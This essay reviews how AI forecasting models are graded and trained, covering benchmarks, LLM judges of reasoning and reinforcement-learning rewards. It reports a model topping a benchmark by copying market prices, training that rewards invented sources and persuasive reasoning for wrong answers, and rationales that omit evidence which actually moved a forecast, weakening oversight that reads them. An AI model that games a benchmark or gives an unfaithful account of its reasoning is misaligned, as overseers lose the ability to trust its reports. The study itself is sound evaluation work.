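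To score the reasoning, the researchers asked the models for more detailed explanations of their forecasts on 100 events. The LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4, gave each explanation one to five points on each of five criteria: its choice of sources, the evidence it took from them, how well it combined that evidence, how well its reasoning led to the final probability, and its treatment of uncertainty.

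| Model | Brier score (lower is better) | Rank | Reasoning score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 1 | 3.88 | 1 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 2 | 3.48 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 3 | 3.41 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 4 | 3.57 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 5 | 2.68 | 5 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash is fourth on accuracy but second on reasoning. It scored higher than Grok 4 on four of the five criteria, all except combining evidence. Ranking the models on that criterion alone would reproduce the Brier ranking with only Claude and Gemini swapped. But with five criteria, one could easily match that well by luck.

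The two rankings have a correlation of 0.7, which is weak evidence with only five models. Two random orderings would agree at least that well about 12% of the time. For all 11 models with both kinds of score, the correlation is about 0.88, but three models at the bottom of both lists account for much of this. Among the other eight, whose Brier scores are all between 0.184 and 0.197, it is about 0.7. The judge can tell a weak model from a strong one, but these results don't show that it can reliably rank the strong ones.

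Human raters scored the reasoning on 170 events using the same instructions as the LLM judge, without knowing which model had written it or what score the judge had given. Over 94% of their scores were within one point of the judge's, so the judge's marks aren't wildly different from people's, but the two may still disagree about which rationales are better. If most rationales deserve a 3 or a 4, two raters can stay within a point of each other while ranking them quite differently. A correlation between the two sets of scores would have been more informative.

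Strong models can be hard to rank by their reasoning, as two forecasts for a 2025 football match between Real Madrid and Al Hilal show. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were given the same ten news items. GPT-4o put Real Madrid's chance of winning at 70%, citing problems with its line-up and a new coach. Gemini cited similar problems but gave more weight to the injury of Al Hilal's top scorer, and put the chance at 79%. Both rationales are sensible, and neither helps a reader much in deciding which probability is better.

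### Benchmarks that score only the number

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench and issues 500 questions for it every two weeks. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and a program generates the other half from data such as inflation figures. The benchmark adjusts Brier scores for question difficulty so that models that answered different questions can be compared.

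This score can't show how a model reached its forecasts. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5 ranked first among models on market questions in 2025 mostly by copying the market prices included in its prompt. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, and on 26 of 122 questions it gave exactly the same number.

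Comparing GPT-4.5's forecasts with the market prices was enough to show that it was copying them, so nobody had to read its rationales to find out. The benchmark now has a separate leaderboard for models that don't see market prices. Copying a market price is a reasonable way to make an accurate forecast, so those forecasts deserved a good score. The score was misleading only for people who wanted to know how well GPT-4.5 would forecast without seeing market prices.

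ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by August 11, 2026. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that 442 of those with enough resolved market questions had done worse than the market price they were given. After a correction for the number of tests, none had clearly done better.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* nevertheless listed systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

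The human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024, so the institute has to estimate how superforecasters would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems kept improving while the human baseline stayed fixed. The institute acknowledges that its estimate becomes less reliable over time and planned to collect new superforecasts in autumn 2026.

Direct competition also suggests that AI has caught up with human forecasters. In February, Metaculus (2026) launched FutureEval, a benchmark that scores probabilities. It tests major models with a standard prompt and runs tournaments where developers' own bots compete for $175,000 a year in prizes. Professional forecasters were still ahead at the launch. In September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time in a contest open to people and machines. Other AIs came second and fifth, according to the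 Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

According to the same article, these systems can explain their forecasts, which helps persuade decision-makers to take them seriously. A bot's good position in the Cup shows that its probabilities have been accurate, but not whether its explanations are sound.

That matters most for questions that may never produce a score. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* agrees that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional questions, but reports that its skill is still uncertain on conditional ones, such as how a Democratic election win would affect the chance of a stock market crash. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, AI models did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. If the Democrats lose, the forecast in this example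 can't be scored, and a reader can judge it only by the model's rationale and its record on other questions.

### A benchmark that grades the reasoning

*TFRBench* (Ahamed, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) grades reasoning directly, but the models predict the next values in a series, such as taxi demand or Apple's share price, instead of the probabilities of events. The researchers divide each forecast's error by the error of a simple rule that repeats the last cycle, so a result below 1 means the forecast was more accurate than the rule.

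An LLM judge, Gemini 3 Pro, compares each model's explanation with a reference explanation and scores it on four criteria: relevance to the subject, correctness about the forecast, relevance of the events it mentions, and consistency between the logic and the numbers. To write the references, AI agents looked up real events, including some from the forecast period, and drafted several explanations. Another agent turned each draft into a forecast. The researchers kept an explanation only if its forecast beat the simple rule and closely matched the explanation.

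Models with higher reasoning scores made smaller errors. The scoring method probably accounts for part of this correlation, because one of the criteria concerns the forecast's correctness and the researchers chose the references for their accuracy. Stronger models also tend to be better at both tasks, as in Prophet Arena.

A more informative test compared the same model with and without written reasoning. Writing out its reasoning before forecasting reduced Gemini 3 Pro's error on solar power from 1.04 to 0.83, but increased its error on Amazon's share price from 0.72 to 1.11. Ahamed and colleagues call the second effect narrative bias, in which the model generates a causal story about what is mostly noise and bases its forecast on it.

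The judge scored the model's reasoning an average of 3.8 out of 5 on solar power and 2.6 on Amazon, so it seems to have identified the weaker explanations. But it had references written with hindsight to compare them with. Someone grading a forecast before the question resolved would have only the rationale, which might sound as convincing for Amazon as for solar power.

### Training on outcomes alone

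Rewarding a model only for how its forecasts turn out still changes its reasoning, because reinforcement learning makes the whole text of a successful attempt more likely. If an attempt cites a poll that doesn't exist and ends with a good forecast, training reinforces the invented poll too. Over many questions, inventions that make forecasts worse should become rarer, but there is no such pressure against inventions that don't affect the forecast.

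An older method, published by Halawi and colleagues in 2024, has the same limitation. They trained a model on the reasoning behind forecasts that beat the crowd. Some of those forecasts must have beaten the crowd by luck, and the training data included their reasoning too.

Outcome rewards must also be used carefully to produce honest probabilities. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, has the model attempt each question several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This division can cancel the benefit of a proper scoring rule.

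Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a model forecasts 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% in four attempts. Each attempt's reward is the negative of its Brier score.

| Forecast | Reward minus average, if the event happens | Reward minus average, if it doesn't | Expected value | Expected value after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.085 | +0.215 | +0.005 | −0.66 |
| 70% | −0.015 | +0.085 | +0.015 | −0.03 |
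| 80% | +0.035 | −0.065 | +0.005 | +0.32 |
| 90% | +0.065 | −0.235 | −0.025 | +0.38 |

Before the division, the correct forecast of 70% has the highest expected value. Afterwards, 90% does, so training would make the model overconfident. The four rewards are about three times as spread out when the event doesn't happen, so dividing by their spread shrinks the heavy penalty that the 90% forecast should receive. Developers can avoid the problem by subtracting the average without dividing.

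Many outcome rewards depend only on whether the answer is correct, not on the stated probability. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) note in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* that such rewards can make calibration worse even as accuracy improves. The Brier term in Damani and colleagues' reward corrects this problem.

In another method, Ma and colleagues train a model's reasoning separately from its stated confidence, because they found that improving accuracy could conflict with improving calibration. This resembles two-track grading, except that neither track measures the quality of the reasoning.

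### Adding a mark for reasoning

Wei and colleagues tested whether a judged mark for reasoning improves on an outcome reward. Their task was answering factual questions with the help of retrieved documents, so it offers only indirect evidence about forecasting. The outcome reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. They then tried three ways of including the reasoning mark:

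- Multiplying: the outcome reward times one plus the reasoning mark.
- Adding: the outcome reward plus a weighted reasoning mark.
- Conditional: the reasoning mark itself if the answer is correct, and the plain outcome reward otherwise.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. Truthfulness is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

| Training reward | Truthfulness | Reasoning score |
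|---|---|---|
| No training | 5.3 | 50.2 |
| Outcome only | 37.2 | 56.6 |
| Outcome and reasoning, multiplied | 37.0 | 54.7 |
| Outcome and reasoning, added | 36.1 | 59.1 |
| Outcome and reasoning, conditional | 35.6 | 55.1 |

None of the three improved truthfulness, and only adding the mark produced better reasoning than the outcome reward alone. The differences are small and some may be due to chance, but the results show no sign that the reasoning mark helped the model answer correctly.

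The formulas may explain part of the disappointing result. If the reasoning mark runs from 0 to 1, multiplying gives a wrong answer −1 when its reasoning is worthless and −2 when its reasoning is perfect, so better reasoning increases the penalty for a wrong answer. Under the conditional reward, a correct answer with a reasoning mark of 0.1 gets barely more than "I don't know". Both formulas would be even less suitable for forecasting, where good reasoning often precedes an unlucky outcome.

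Outcome training raised the reasoning score by 6.4 points without rewarding reasoning directly. Most of that rise probably came from the model giving more correct answers. Before training, the reasoning score averaged 92% for correct answers and 12% for wrong ones. At those averages, the increase in correct answers alone would have raised the overall reasoning score by about four points.

Those averages also show that the reasoning mark followed correctness closely on this task and had little information to add to the outcome reward. A forecast's outcome is much noisier, so an accurate reasoning mark could add more. But the reasoning would also be harder to mark accurately, because a forecast has no known answer and the documents can't settle it. The rubric that Chai and colleagues use to train a forecaster depends on a judge marking reasoning accurately. LLM judges often accept persuasive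 reasoning for wrong answers, and a model trained on their marks would learn to produce more of it.

The method of checking answers matters too. Wei and colleagues normally had an LLM decide whether each answer matched the correct one. When they replaced the LLM with a simple rule, truthfulness fell from 37.2 to −3.6, and the model learned to answer "I don't know" to most questions. An LLM judge can therefore be valuable in training even if it checks only the answers, not the reasoning. Probability forecasts on yes-or-no questions don't need this kind of judge, except perhaps to establish what happened.

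### Whether the rationale reports the reasoning

Grading a model's reasoning is most useful if the text describes how the model reached its forecast. Sarfati and colleagues tested this in July 2026 on Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained to forecast by reinforcement learning. The model reads several news articles, reasons in writing, then gives a short answer and the probability that it is right.

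The researchers removed one article at a time and checked whether the forecast and the written reasoning changed. They ran each prompt three times and compared the wording of the reasoning, allowing for normal variation between runs. In 460 cases, removing an article moved the probability by more than five percentage points. In 107 of these (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance. Across all 1,303 removals, the size of the change in the forecast correlated at only 0.22 with the size of the change in the text.

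The 23% figure is rough. With only three runs per prompt, some forecasts may have moved by chance, in which case their rationales would not be expected to change. But when a removal has no real effect on the text, the measured change will still be above zero about half the time, so the share of unchanged rationales could be higher than 23%.

The written reasoning was much more revealing when the researchers added a misleading article. On 81% of 489 questions, the forecast moved toward the fake evidence and the reasoning mentioned it. On another 15%, the reasoning mentioned the article but the forecast did not follow it. The forecast followed the article without any mention of it on only 12 questions. In most cases, a grader could have spotted the fake source by reading the reasoning, but not from the probability alone.

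A third test measured how much the written reasoning affects the forecast. The researchers made a larger version of the model answer immediately, without reasoning. On two-thirds of the main test questions, it gave the same answer that it most often gave after reasoning, and its confidence with and without reasoning was strongly correlated (0.90). Reasoning increased accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning led the model to the correct one 4% of the time.

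Similarly, Yang and colleagues found that asking larger models for a fuller explanation did not significantly change the Brier score of any of the 12 they tested. They suggest that the explanation served mainly as a structured summary.

An explanation written after the model has settled on an answer may leave out evidence that affected the answer, as the removals showed, and the reader can't tell when this has happened. The explanation may still be accurate. People often see an answer at once and can still give their real reasons for it.

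Reasoning matters more on some tasks than on others. In *TFRBench*, it greatly improved accuracy in some cases and greatly reduced it in others. The questions for Eternis-Forecaster seem to have required little reasoning when the articles were good. The model was right roughly nine times out of ten when the articles mentioned the correct answer, compared with about three in ten otherwise. An AI agent that runs its own searches has to find the evidence before it can settle on a forecast. A log of its searches and sources is a more reliable record than its explanation, because software can create the log automatically.

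### What a grader loses by not reading it

If a rationale contains little information about how the model reached its forecast, the grader loses less when it is hidden. One experiment hints at how much information a forecaster's probability can already contain. Sarfati and colleagues trained a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity while it reasons, to predict whether the model's answer would be right. Given one correct and one wrong answer, the probe scored the correct one higher about 76% of the time. The probabilities that Eternis-Forecaster stated distinguished correct answers from wrong ones equally well.

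However, the probe was better calibrated. When the model's stated confidence was 93%, it was right only 70% of the time, and at 75% it was right 44% of the time. An organiser could correct much of this overconfidence using resolved questions, without reading the reasoning.

The stated probability left out more in GLM-4.5-Air, a larger model that the researchers used without further training. The probe ranked the correct answer higher 78% of the time, compared with 69% for the stated probability, so the model's internal activity contained information about accuracy that its stated probability didn't. The study didn't test whether a grader could have found that information in the written reasoning.

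A rationale can also be useful as a briefing even if the facts in it had no influence on the forecast, but that doesn't make it reliable evidence of what the model will do on the next question.

The loss of reliability is more serious for oversight. Someone who reads the reasoning to check whether a model relies on a bad source will catch only the sources mentioned there. Hiding the text would prevent them from catching even those, so an organiser who grades only the probability still has a reason to store the reasoning and inspect some of it.

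Changing the evidence and rerunning the model is a stronger check than reading the rationale. An organiser can remove an article and see whether the probability moves, even if the rationale doesn't mention that article. Probes of the model's internal activity offer another check. In the 107 cases where the forecast moved but the text didn't, the probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the forecast 79% of the time. But training a probe requires resolved questions and access to the model's internal activity, which outside organisers usually don't have for commercial models.
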